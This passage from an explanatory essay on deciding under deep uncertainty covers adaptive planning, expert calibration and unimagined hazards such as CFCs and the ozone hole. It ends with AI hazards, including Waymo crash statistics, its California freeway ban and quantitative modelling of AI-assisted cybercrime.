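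On maximin, both are partly right. Sniedovich's proof is sound, but he makes the two procedures match by changing the payoffs, and Ben-Haim is right that they require different information and can recommend different policies. On the main objection, Sniedovich has the stronger argument, because letting the sets grow without limit does not help if the calculation stops at the first failure. Ben-Haim himself accepts that a different best guess will usually change the decision.

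Analysts can check how much the starting guess matters by repeating the calculation from several guesses. When the town needs €4 million, the dike fails above 75 centimetres and the wall above 100 whatever the guess, so the wall is more robust for any guess below 75. The investor's choice, however, depends on the guess.

### Signposts and triggers

A dike that a town can raise later works because someone measures the sea level and the town has agreed in advance how to respond. Around 1993, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND applied a similar idea to the US Army's plans after the Cold War. They searched each plan for assumptions that would make it fail if they proved false, and looked for events that would show an assumption was failing. Walker and colleagues later developed this into a method for public planning. Their example is an airport near a built-up area that may need a new runway.

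The planners first define success, a step Walker thinks most studies neglect. Here it means having enough capacity to avoid long delays without leaving expensive runways idle. Their basic policy is to build the runway, which will succeed only if demand keeps growing and the neighbours do not protest too strongly about the noise.

They then look for ways the policy could fail, which Walker calls vulnerabilities. Protest is almost certain, so the airport offers money to people in the noisiest zone on the day it approves the runway. Demand is less certain. It could collapse in a financial crisis or grow so fast that the new runway is soon full. Walker uses scenarios at this stage, including very unpleasant ones, but only to discover ways of failing, so nobody has to believe that they cover every possible future.

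For the vulnerabilities that may never materialise, the planners choose signposts, which are quantities to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which they will act. If demand exceeds the new runway's capacity, they will move cargo flights or low-cost airlines to nearby airports. This plan costs little to draw up, and the airport can carry it out quickly once the signpost reaches its trigger.

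Setting the triggers is the hard part, and Walker gives no values for them. Suppose the airport can tolerate an average delay of 15 minutes, delays are growing by two minutes a year, and moving the cargo flights takes two years. The trigger must then be no higher than 15 − 2 × 2 = 11 minutes. If delays start growing by four minutes a year once the trigger is reached, the average will be 19 minutes by the time the flights have moved. A lower trigger would protect against that, but it might mean moving flights that could have stayed. The trigger depends on an assumption about how fast delays grow, so planners need to review it too.

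Some failures cannot be remedied after they happen. If demand collapses after the airport has poured the concrete, no contingency plan will recover the money. The airport could build in stages or reserve land for later, but then it pays for flexibility it may not use. Walker also notes that current laws do not always allow an outside event to trigger a policy change automatically.

In 2011 he said that researchers still had to establish whether the method worked, and that he and his colleagues had begun computer experiments. Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau published the results in 2012. They used a simple, fast model to test a fixed plan and an adaptive plan for an airport in a wide range of simulated futures. The fixed plan did better in only a small part of the range. The adaptive plan's results also varied less across futures, so the airport would have been less uncertain about the outcome.

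This supports adaptive planning, within limits. The researchers wrote the adaptive plan knowing which futures the program could generate, an advantage real planners lack. A fixed plan is also a weak comparison, because real managers improvise when a plan is failing. And the trigger always works in the simulation, which doesn't include people lobbying to ignore it or to cancel the compensation.

### With a list of futures and without one

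All of these methods work when analysts can list the possible futures but not their probabilities, and some are still partly useful when analysts cannot list even the futures.

| Method | What people must supply | What remains if nobody can list the futures |
|---|---|---|
| Robust decision making | Policies, a model, a range for each uncertain input | Very little, since the computer varies only the inputs it has |
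| Info-gap | Policies, a model, one best guess, a minimum result | A safety margin for errors in the quantities already in the model |
| Adaptive planning | A basic policy, a definition of success, signposts | Monitoring of results, and options kept open |

Schiphol shows why monitoring is more reliable than the other methods. Robust decision making with the 1995 forecasters' model would have explored thousands of paths for national income without simulating KLM's transfer traffic. A signpost for the share of transfer passengers would have detected the change, but only someone who already suspected it would have chosen that signpost. Comparing the total number of passengers each year with the highest forecast would have revealed a problem whatever the cause.

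Planners can therefore detect some surprises by watching the outcomes they care about as well as the causes they have thought of. This works if the surprise unfolds slowly and leaves time to respond, as at Schiphol, where planners had several years. It gives no warning of a sudden disaster, because the outcome doesn't change until the disaster happens.

### Cooke's objection

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has spent much of his career testing experts' probabilities, complains in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change* (Cooke, 2014) that the phrase "deep uncertainty" has become an excuse for not quantifying. He traces its first documented use to evidence that the climate scientist Stephen Schneider gave to the US Senate in 2003. Yet Schneider had spent years asking for probabilities for the emissions scenarios.

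Many economists who refuse to assign probabilities to climate outcomes call the uncertainty "Knightian". Cooke answers that they have not read enough of Knight, who offered "subjective probability" as another name for what he meant. Knight wrote before Ramsey had shown how to measure such a probability, so his doubts reflect the theory of his time. Cooke also found a passage in which Knight suggests judging a man's estimates by his other decisions "in all sorts of situations", which Cooke sees as an early version of scoring experts.

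Cooke is right that Knight did not prove that such odds are impossible. But Knight also warned against treating a businessman's rating of his own estimate as an objective probability, so he does not fully support either side. The RAND definition does not depend on what Knight meant.

Cooke's case against leaving uncertainty in words is stronger. In 2010 a report by the US National Research Council expressed at least "high confidence" in each of six statements about the climate, and defined high confidence as at least eight chances in ten. If each statement has exactly an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true could be anything from 0 to 80 percent, depending on how they are connected. The report therefore does not support high confidence in the whole list. Cooke calls doubt that comes from vague terms like these "shallow uncertainty" and thinks people could remove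 it by defining what they mean.

His alternative is structured expert judgment, which, unlike an ordinary survey of experts, includes a test. Each expert answers the questions that matter and also some calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. The expert gives three numbers for each quantity, and the true value should have a 5 percent chance of lying below the lowest, 50 percent below the middle one and 95 percent below the highest. Over ten questions, about nine true values should therefore fall between the lowest and highest numbers.

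In a study of computer security with 13 experts and ten calibration questions, the best expert caught nine true values and the worst caught one. Someone whose ranges really had a 90 percent chance of containing the truth would catch only one in ten with a probability of about

10 × 0.9 × 0.1⁹ ≈ 0.000000009,

or roughly one in a hundred million. Analysts score each expert for this kind of accuracy and for giving narrow ranges, since an expert could catch every value by making the ranges enormous. They multiply the two scores and give the experts with the best results the most weight in the combined answer.

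### How well experts do

In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) collected 49 studies from 2006 onwards with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the experts, about a quarter, gave ranges that a standard statistical test would not reject at the 5 percent level. Cooke reports that weighting experts by how often others cite them worked about as well as weighting them equally, and worse than weighting them by their scores.

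Most studies included at least one expert who passed, so the scores can be useful if they reflect skill. To test whether they do, Cooke and his co-authors randomly shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. The real panel's average accuracy was among the top 5 percent of shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if differences between experts were only luck.

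They also set the weights using only some of the calibration questions, then compared the weighted answer with a plain average of the experts on the rest. Score-based weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies. Fair coin tosses would produce such a lopsided result less than once in a million tries. The gain came from narrower ranges. The plain average was slightly more accurate, with a mean accuracy score of 0.54 against 0.43, so a cautious official might reasonably prefer it.

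Other researchers have found smaller differences. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one calibration question at a time in 14 studies. Score-based weights did better in nine of them, which could easily be luck. Cooke replies that this check is unfair, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong increases that expert's weight in predicting the answer to that question. The objection is reasonable, and later checks hold back more questions at once. But most of the favourable evidence comes from people who developed the method, and Cooke and colleagues concede that it validates the general procedure, not the weights in any one study.

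When there are few calibration questions, the answers to just three of them can decide which experts' opinions count. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, three questions were held back in every possible combination. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these trials, and for seven of the eight, that weight ranged from none to all of it.

The choice of weights matters to engineers who build dikes. In 2012 twelve experts estimated how much the Greenland ice sheet would add to the sea by 2100. Each gave a level that they thought had a 5 percent chance of being exceeded, and these ranged from 15 to 120 centimetres. Weighting the experts equally gives a combined level of about 80 centimetres, which is more than the 60 that the town's low dike holds back. Weighting them by their scores gives about 30, which the dike would hold back.

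### What the odds leave open

People who work on deep uncertainty can accept nearly all of this evidence and still keep their methods. Cooke's evidence shows that experts who score well on some questions tend to score well on similar ones. But experts can be tested only on questions whose answers are already known, and skill at those may not carry over to forecasts of the ice in 2100.

Expert odds also deal with only one item in the RAND definition, and they cannot settle what the town should value. Cooke himself accepts that probability does not suit people's own choices, such as whether he will clean his cellar next week. He could not reveal his odds by betting on it, because a large enough prize would make him clean it. Governments that ask for the probability of high emissions have partly the same problem, because their own choices affect emissions.

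Robust decision making can use expert odds without depending on them. The town's calculation produced a threshold of 7.5 percent for the probability of a high sea and a rich town, so the town could now ask the experts about that one probability. If their answers run from 15 to 60 percent, all of them are above the threshold and the disagreement does not matter. If they run from 2 to 20 percent, they fall on both sides of it, and the town knows which disagreement to pay someone to investigate.

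A team that collects probabilities first has to ask about every uncertainty, and may spend its budget on differences that would never change the decision. But if it refuses to collect any, it may lose the best information it could get.

### When the methods repay their cost

Robust decision making is the most expensive of these methods. It needs a model that captures the main choices and runs fast enough for thousands of trials, and many organisations cannot afford to build one. The Bureau of Reclamation first had RAND test the method on the Colorado River, and adopted it for the main study only after seeing the results.

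A rough calculation shows when a study is worth the expense. Suppose the town would otherwise have built the low dike, and p is 20 percent. The low dike's average regret is at least 40 × 0.2 = €8 million, compared with €3 million for the dike that the town can raise, so a study that changes the council's mind saves at least €5 million on average. A €500,000 study would be well worth its cost even if it had only a one in five chance of changing the decision. It would make no sense for a €200,000 drainage ditch, because the study would cost more than the ditch.

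The saving also depends on there being a better policy to find. If one option does best in every future, a few runs will show it. If the town can cheaply undo a mistake, it may do better to build something small and learn from it. Info-gap needs fewer runs and suits engineers who have a decent estimate and a clear minimum requirement, provided they repeat the analysis from other estimates. Adaptive planning can start with a meeting and a list of ways the plan could fail, but it is of little use if nobody keeps measuring or has the power to act when a trigger is reached.

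There is little direct evidence that any of these methods improves decisions. Walker quotes Dewar and colleagues, who explain that a planner sees only one future and, without a rival plan running alongside the first, nobody can tell whether a good outcome came from the method or from luck. The methods are therefore easiest to justify where they cost little compared with a mistake. A town that can afford only one dike design has no use for ten thousand model runs, but it would still benefit from deciding at what sea level it will start saving for the next dike.

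## What can be said about hazards nobody has imagined

A town can agree on a sea level that will trigger action because it knows the sea may rise. Planners cannot set a trigger for a hazard nobody has imagined. The uncertainty matrix has no column for total ignorance because people cannot list the things they are totally ignorant of. Something can be classed as total ignorance only in hindsight or by someone who knows more.

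Some people may already know about a hazard that others have not imagined. When oil companies began adding a chemical called MTBE to petrol to replace lead, officials judged it by what specialists knew about engines, combustion and air pollution. They essentially disregarded available information that MTBE lasts a long time in groundwater and makes it taste and smell bad. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, from a 2001 study of past hazards, calls this "institutional ignorance" and uses "societal ignorance" for cases where nobody has the information. Better communication can cure institutional ignorance but not societal ignorance.

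### CFCs and the ozone layer

Around 1930 American manufacturers began to fill refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) instead of poisonous or flammable gases. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe in a kitchen. For more than 40 years nobody suspected that they might damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation.

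In the early 1970s scientists knew that CFCs were in the air and that the ozone layer was vulnerable, but they were totally ignorant of the connection. *Ozone and CFC's*, a chronology, reports fears in 1970 and 1971 that supersonic airliners such as Concorde would harm the ozone layer. The British scientist James Lovelock had meanwhile found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, and in 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that they presented "no conceivable hazard".

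In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland found that CFCs could destroy ozone. CFCs do not break down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom survives its reactions with ozone and can destroy thousands of molecules. Scientists could now describe the harm but could not put firm odds on its size, so the thinning of the ozone layer became a scenario uncertainty. A year later, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021), another scientist warned that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. People had been arguing about CFCs for a year without noticing this second danger.

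Governments began to restrict CFCs before anyone had measured serious damage to the ozone layer. The United States banned them as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community adopted a voluntary limit on production in 1979. But nobody had yet imagined an ozone hole. Scientists expected ozone to thin slowly across the world. In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring. Researchers later identified the cause as reactions on the surface of cloud particles in the polar cold, which the earlier models had left out.

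Farman's team found the ozone hole while taking measurements for other purposes. A satellite programme set up to watch the ozone layer had already detected major losses, but its analysts considered the readings suspect and set them aside. The discovery turned total ignorance into recognized ignorance, because scientists could now measure the hole but did not know its cause or whether it would spread.

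| Date | What happened | Worldwide thinning | Antarctic hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1930 | Manufacturers introduce CFCs | Total ignorance | Total ignorance |
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland propose a mechanism | Scenario uncertainty | Total ignorance |
| 1985 | Farman's team reports the hole | Scenario uncertainty | Recognized ignorance |

An official who wrote "scenario uncertainty" beside CFCs in 1980 would have been right about the hazard she had in mind, the gradual thinning of the ozone layer, but could not have known that her entry missed the Antarctic ozone hole. Luckily, measures against the thinning also reduced the hole, because the same chlorine caused both. In 1989 ministers meeting in Brussels accepted the need to end production of the main CFCs, and Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited this to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

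### Adding "something else" to the list

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor listing the diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms can add "some unknown disease" to make the list complete by definition. This kind of entry is called a catch-all hypothesis. If analysts could give it a probability and update that probability as evidence came in, they could treat unimagined hazards as statistical uncertainty.

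*G.A. Barnard* (2015), a blog post, reprints an argument among statisticians about this idea, published in 1962. Savage recommended the catch-all and thought its probability was usually "definitely very small". The British statistician George Barnard responded by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads if "something else" is true. Nobody knows that probability, but Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities, requires it. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's earlier probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

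*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates the problem with a food inspector who secretly tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. All five test positive. She assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1 percent of its dishes and a careless one 20 percent. The probability of five positives is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it is careless. If she thought the two equally likely before the tests, she should now think the kitchen is about three million times as likely to be careless as careful.

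Suppose that she had also set aside 1 percent for "something else" and divided the rest equally. The probability of "something else" after the tests then depends on a likelihood that she has to invent:

| Likelihood of five positives under "something else" | Probability of "something else" after the tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 percent |
| 0.00032 | 2 percent |
| 0.01 | 39 percent |
| 1 | 98 percent |

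The entry includes test strips that always turn positive, strips that never do, and every possibility she has not thought of, so she has no basis for choosing a row. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 that anyone who estimates this likelihood is trying "to guess the future history of science".

The starting probability is no easier to find. Salmon reports that another philosopher, Abner Shimony, disagreed with Savage's view that it is very small. Shimony argued in 1970 that science is difficult and its proposed theories often fail, so scientists should give those theories fairly low probabilities and the catch-all a fairly high one, though he did not think the catch-all's probability should be a number. In the 1962 discussion, Dennis Lindley called this probability ε, the letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities. Barnard remarked that "choice of letter has an emotional significance"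 and pointed out that the probability could be anything up to 1.

Lindley replied that every probability is conditional on something, so a statistician can report the odds among the hypotheses people have suggested and add new ones as they appear. This is reasonable, but Barnard saw that it makes probabilities hard to compare. If two agencies each put the chance that a chemical is harmful at 1 percent, but one considered only cancer and the other also considered damage to the ozone layer, their figures do not mean the same thing.

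Wenmackers and Romeijn turn Lindley's approach into a rule. Most of the time the inspector leaves the catch-all out and treats her probabilities as conditional on her list. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she takes it out of the catch-all, gives it the probability she would have given it at the start, and works out how likely the evidence she already has would be if it were true. The probabilities of the old hypotheses fall, but the ratios between them stay the same.

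Five positives out of five are very unlikely even in a careless kitchen, so the inspector begins to wonder whether her strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she starts with equal probabilities for a careful kitchen, a careless kitchen and contaminated strips, she should now give contamination 99.97 percent. If the strips are good, the kitchen is still three million times as likely to be careless as careful, but the probability that they are good is now only 0.03 percent. Contaminated strips reveal nothing about the kitchen, so if she originally thought it as likely to be careless as careful, her probability that it is careless falls from 99.99997 percent, before she considered contamination, to about 50 percent.

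Standard Bayesian updating cannot add a hypothesis to the list, because a hypothesis outside the list has a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by a likelihood leaves it at zero. The repair lets people extend their list without contradicting themselves, and lets old evidence support a new idea. But it assigns no probability to the catch-all. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes the same objection to estimates of human extinction from AI. The repair also gives the inspector no rule for when to start looking for a new hypothesis.

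The repair has another drawback. If a Bayesian's fixed list of hypotheses includes the true one, the forecasts come to agree with it as data accumulate. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule loses this guarantee, because someone could keep adding false hypotheses tailored to fit past data. A revised rule restores a version of the guarantee by not counting earlier evidence in favor of a new hypothesis. Under that rule, the inspector would have to test her strips on something she knows is clean.

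### Models of people who are unaware

Economists have met the same difficulty in modelling what people know. They usually represent a person's knowledge with a list of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. A person knows something if it is true in every state she considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that, under a few conditions that seem obvious, a model of this kind cannot represent someone who is unaware of something.

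Suppose a refrigerator engineer in 1950 is unaware that CFCs might destroy ozone, and call her unawareness of this N.

1. Someone unaware of a thing is also unaware of her unawareness, so the engineer is unaware of N.
2. Someone unaware of a thing does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it. So she does not know that she does not know N.
3. Nobody can know that she is unaware of a particular thing, since she would have to think of it. "The engineer does not know N" is therefore true in every state.
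4. A person knows whatever is true in every state. So the engineer does know that she does not know N, which contradicts step 2.

Some later writers reject the conclusion. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) replaces the condition in step 4 with a weaker one. That condition is the most natural one to dispute, because a person can hardly know a truth about ozone, however certain, if she has never thought of ozone. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that ordinary lists of states can represent two of them. Other economists use several lists, with vocabularies ranging from poorer to richer, and give the unaware person one of the poorer lists. Whoever builds such a model must already have the richer list, so a modeller today can use it to describe the engineer of 1950, but the engineer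 could not have used it to discover what she was missing.

In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø used conditions on people's choices to derive a rule for adjusting probabilities when a new possibility is added to the list. The rule takes the new possibility's probability from the others in proportion to their current probabilities. They called it reverse Bayesianism, because Bayes' rule does the opposite when evidence rules out a possibility, sharing its probability among the others in proportion. Suppose the coastal town's engineers give their four futures 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and then a colleague points out that tall ice cliffs might collapse and raise the sea by several metres. If they give this 20 percent, the others become 32, 24, 16 and 8 percent.

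Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule keeps the probabilities of the old futures in the ratio 4:3:2:1. That is reasonable if the news does not affect how likely the old futures are relative to one another. But engineers who learn that ice cliffs can collapse may also conclude that a partial collapse is possible, which makes a very fast sea-level rise more likely relative to a slow one. The rule also does not determine the 20 percent probability given to the new future.

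### Counting the things seen only once

In one situation people can estimate the chance of something that nobody has thought of. During the Second World War Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good needed to estimate the chance of meeting items missing from their records while breaking German codes. Their estimate, which Good published in 1953, is

chance that the next item is new ≈ (number of items seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

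If a water board has logged 200 pump breakdowns with 30 different causes, and 12 of the causes occur only once, the chance that the next breakdown has a cause not in the log is about 12/200, or 6 percent. This is because each of those 12 breakdowns would have had a new cause to someone who had read only the other 199 entries. For another board with 200 breakdowns and 30 causes, only two of which occur once, the chance is about 1 percent.

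A water board might face statistical uncertainty about whether a surprise will come, because it knows the odds, and ignorance about what the surprise will be. It can use the odds to decide how many general-purpose mechanics to employ.

The estimate assumes that breakdowns keep coming from the same source. If the board replaces its pumps with computer-controlled ones, the old log gives almost no information about new causes of failure. The estimate also depends on how finely the clerk sorts the causes. With enough detail, all 200 breakdowns would have unique causes, and the estimate would be 100 percent. The 6 percent measures only how often surprises happen, not how much damage they do, and a single one could flood the district.

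Past experience is a poorer guide to the hazards of a new chemical than to those of a new pump. Regulators cannot treat CFCs as a random draw from the same population as earlier chemicals, because chemists invent substances to behave differently from existing ones. The record of earlier chemicals is also incomplete, since some harms take decades to discover. A regulator who counted surprises in 1970 would have listed CFCs among the chemicals without any, after 40 years of use.

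### Precaution without a named hazard

People can limit the damage from a hazard even if nobody can identify it in advance or estimate its odds. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from 14 histories of fisheries, chemicals, medicines and other hazards in *Late lessons from early warnings*, which Harremoës, Gee and colleagues published for the European Environment Agency in 2001.

The histories are less informative about total ignorance than they might seem, because only a few of the cases, such as CFCs, surprised everyone. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* say that some costly consequences could not have been foreseen, but also that officials clearly ignored many warnings. Doctors and inspectors had warned about asbestos since 1898, and animal tests in 1937 gave early signs of trouble with PCBs, oily chemicals used in electrical equipment. The editors also chose cases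 where something had gone wrong, so the collection does not show how often precautions would have stopped something harmless.

CFCs did have warning signs that required no theory about ozone. They were artificial and new, they lasted a long time, and they spread everywhere. The European Environment Agency points out that people could have deduced from the start that any problem they caused would take many years to go away. Suppose a factory releases the same amount of a gas every year, and the gas stays in the air for an average of T years. After t years the air contains

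T × (1 − e^(−t/T))

years' worth of releases. CFC-12, one of the commonest CFCs, lasts roughly a century. After 40 years the air holds 33 years' worth, and 20 years after the factory stops it still holds 27. If the gas lasts one year on average, the air never holds more than one year's worth, and 20 years after the factory stops almost nothing is left. The calculation requires no knowledge of what the gas does.

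Persistence alone is a poor reason for a ban. The stability that makes CFCs persist also made them safe in kitchens, and a rule against all persistent new chemicals would have left poisonous gases in refrigerators. It makes more sense to restrict the uses that release the most for the least benefit. An aerosol can releases all its propellant into the air, while a refrigerator keeps its gas sealed for years. American regulators banned aerosol uses first, in 1978, and could have done so decades earlier without knowing that chlorine destroys ozone.

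Checking whether a product works also protects people from unknown side-effects. From the 1940s doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. Trials in 1953 showed that DES did not reduce the risk in certain groups of women, but companies went on marketing it. Around 1970 doctors discovered that it had caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of the women's daughters, a hazard nobody had imagined in 1953. If regulators had withdrawn DES as ineffective after the trials, they would have prevented some of these cancers.

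Monitoring can reveal a surprise whatever its cause. Ozone measurements over Antarctica did so, and a yearly passenger count could have done so at Schiphol. Monitoring can still fail if analysts discard readings they do not expect, as happened in the satellite programme. An absence of findings also means little if nobody has looked. British officials cited the lack of evidence that mad cow disease was dangerous, but no one ever surveyed how many infected cattle without symptoms were entering the food supply.

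Monitoring is least useful for persistent substances, because by the time somebody measures the harm, decades of releases may already be in the air. It works best alongside limits on how long substances can persist, which leave time to correct a mistake.

Engineers also protect against unnamed causes by leaving a margin. A dike built half a metre higher than the forecast requires will hold back up to half a metre of extra water, even if nobody foresaw what raised it. The extra height will not help if animals burrow through the base. A margin covers unknown causes only when they affect a quantity the engineers have already considered, such as water level.

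The European Environment Agency also recommends relying on several technologies to reduce the cost of surprises. Suppose each of three refrigerants has a 5 percent chance of proving disastrous, independently of the others. A country that uses only one has a 5 percent chance of having to replace all its refrigerators. If it uses the three equally, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, but it will then usually have to replace only a third. The average number of replacements is the same either way. Using several refrigerants is worthwhile if replacing everything at once would cost more than three times as much as replacing a third, which is likely when factories can build only a limited number of refrigerators a year.

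## Where AI hazards sit on the scale, 2023 to 2026

Companies sold CFCs for more than 40 years before anyone could place their effect on ozone on the scale of uncertainty. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes much faster, and its hazards fall at every level of the scale. Driverless taxis have crash records about as reliable as New York's fire records, while estimates of the chance that people will lose control of AI are not based on any record of past cases.

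### Driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82 percent lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same places.

Waymo's rate comes from about 182 crashes. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, chance alone moves such a count by about √182 ≈ 13 in either direction. A 95 percent interval then runs from about 155 to 209 crashes, or 0.57 to 0.77 per million miles, and even the upper end is about a fifth of the human rate. Crashes that seriously injure or kill someone are rarer. Waymo had three, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With so few cases, Waymo's true average could be as high as nine, still far below 58. The uncertainty here is statistical, and most of it comes from variability.

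The figure for human drivers is less certain. American officials estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the police count to allow for them. Waymo acknowledges that a confidence interval for this correction is hard to calculate and that underreporting may differ between cities. But the gap is large enough that Waymo's rate would still be much lower without the correction. The human rate would fall from 3.77 to 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent.

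An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that in Austin, one of the four cities, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84 percent fewer injury crashes. Both can be right, since the institute counted crashes serious enough to report to the police between 2021 and 2024, while Waymo counted injuries up to June 2026. Still, the average may not apply in a new city.

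Waymo's figures for human drivers leave out freeways, and the company began carrying passengers on them only in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes what followed. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026, reported more than a dozen cases of cars driving into closed work zones in June, and resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November three cars entered a closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco, and the next day a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of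 its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

Waymo says that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents". The department called them recurrent. Counting injuries cannot settle the disagreement, because the count leaves out cars that drove through a work zone without hitting anyone. Even 20 harmless entries in a row could not rule out a 14 percent chance of injuring a worker on each entry, because at that risk such a run would still happen about 5 percent of the time. Waymo also changes its software after such incidents, so a record of the old software is only a rough guide to the new one.

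Officials can list what might happen in a work zone, from a blocked lane to a dead worker, but they cannot give reliable odds, so this is scenario uncertainty. It comes mostly from lack of knowledge about how the software handles unusual roads. Closed-course tests could reduce it, and the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect work zones and emergency vehicles before it reopens the freeways.

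The recall over work zones was Waymo's sixth. Earlier ones dealt with flooded roads, stopped school buses, gates and chains, utility poles, and vehicles under tow. Turing and Good's formula, which counts things seen only once, puts the chance that the next recall has a new cause at 6/6, or 100 percent, because all six had different causes. Six cases are too few to take that figure literally, and work zones have already caused trouble again. But the list is good evidence that surprises will continue, even though nobody can predict what the next one will be.

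### Criminals with AI

AI can write convincing fraudulent emails and look for weaknesses in software, so it can help people who attack computer systems. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate by how much. They modelled nine types of attack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by governments. For each they estimated

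yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An attack succeeds only if every step works, so small improvements at each step compound. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each has a 60 percent chance of working if the earlier ones did. The attack then succeeds 0.6⁵ ≈ 8 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70 percent, the attack succeeds 0.7⁵ ≈ 17 percent of the time, more than twice as often.

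To connect these quantities to what AI can do, the team used two sets of tasks for testing AI systems, known as benchmarks. One has 40 hacking puzzles and the other has 40 real software flaws. In October 2025 the best results were 55 percent on the puzzles and 12.5 percent on the flaws. Nine security experts considered a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock the company's files and demand money. They estimated each quantity assuming the criminals had an AI that could solve a given task. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

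A Monte Carlo simulation then turned the answers into a distribution of yearly losses. For each run, the computer picked one expert at random and drew every quantity from that expert's ranges, so a run based on a pessimist was pessimistic throughout. Mixing experts within a run would let high and low guesses partly cancel out, making the result look more certain than it is. The earlier fire engine example had a similar flaw because it treated slow traffic and busy crews as independent.

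In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI, and much higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task. The spread of possible losses also grew with the AI's ability in nearly every scenario, as one would expect when people guess about systems they have not seen.

The output looks like statistical uncertainty because it is a probability distribution, and it would count as shallow uncertainty under Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau's 2010 definition. The 2003 definition also requires that the statistics describe the uncertainty adequately, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

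Murray and colleagues did not test their nine experts on questions with known answers, a step Cooke's method requires. They instead checked whether experts who strayed from the group's average also gave wider ranges. Some of these experts did, while others hardly did. Murray and colleagues point out that the whole group could still be far from the truth, and that no objective data link a benchmark score to the success of real attacks. One expert apparently overlooked the starting figure for attacks without AI and gave a value three times lower.

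The estimates for the other eight scenarios are less well supported because they came from a language model (an AI system that produces text) playing five different security experts. One human specialist reviewed the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare the two, the model's probabilities were close to the human ones, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total losses, in some cases more than ten times as large. The model also estimated that AI would reduce losses from espionage and from ransomware against large companies. The team attributes this partly to the model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its estimates having narrower ranges than the starting figures.

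The expected loss, the number decision makers usually want, is also sensitive to extreme results. In the human experts' distribution, the average lay above the middle half of the results. If nine runs gave a loss of €1 million and one gave €100 million, for example, the average would be €10.9 million, more than ten times the usual result and almost entirely due to the one extreme run. Murray and colleagues admit that people find it hard to estimate such extremes by intuition.

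They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and offer them for comparing risks and finding disagreements. The numbers do help with finding disagreements. Two experts who both say that AI will double the danger may disagree about how. One may expect twice as many attackers, which calls for more police work, and the other a doubled chance of success, which calls for better defences. Giving a number for each factor shows this difference, which a word like "high" would hide.

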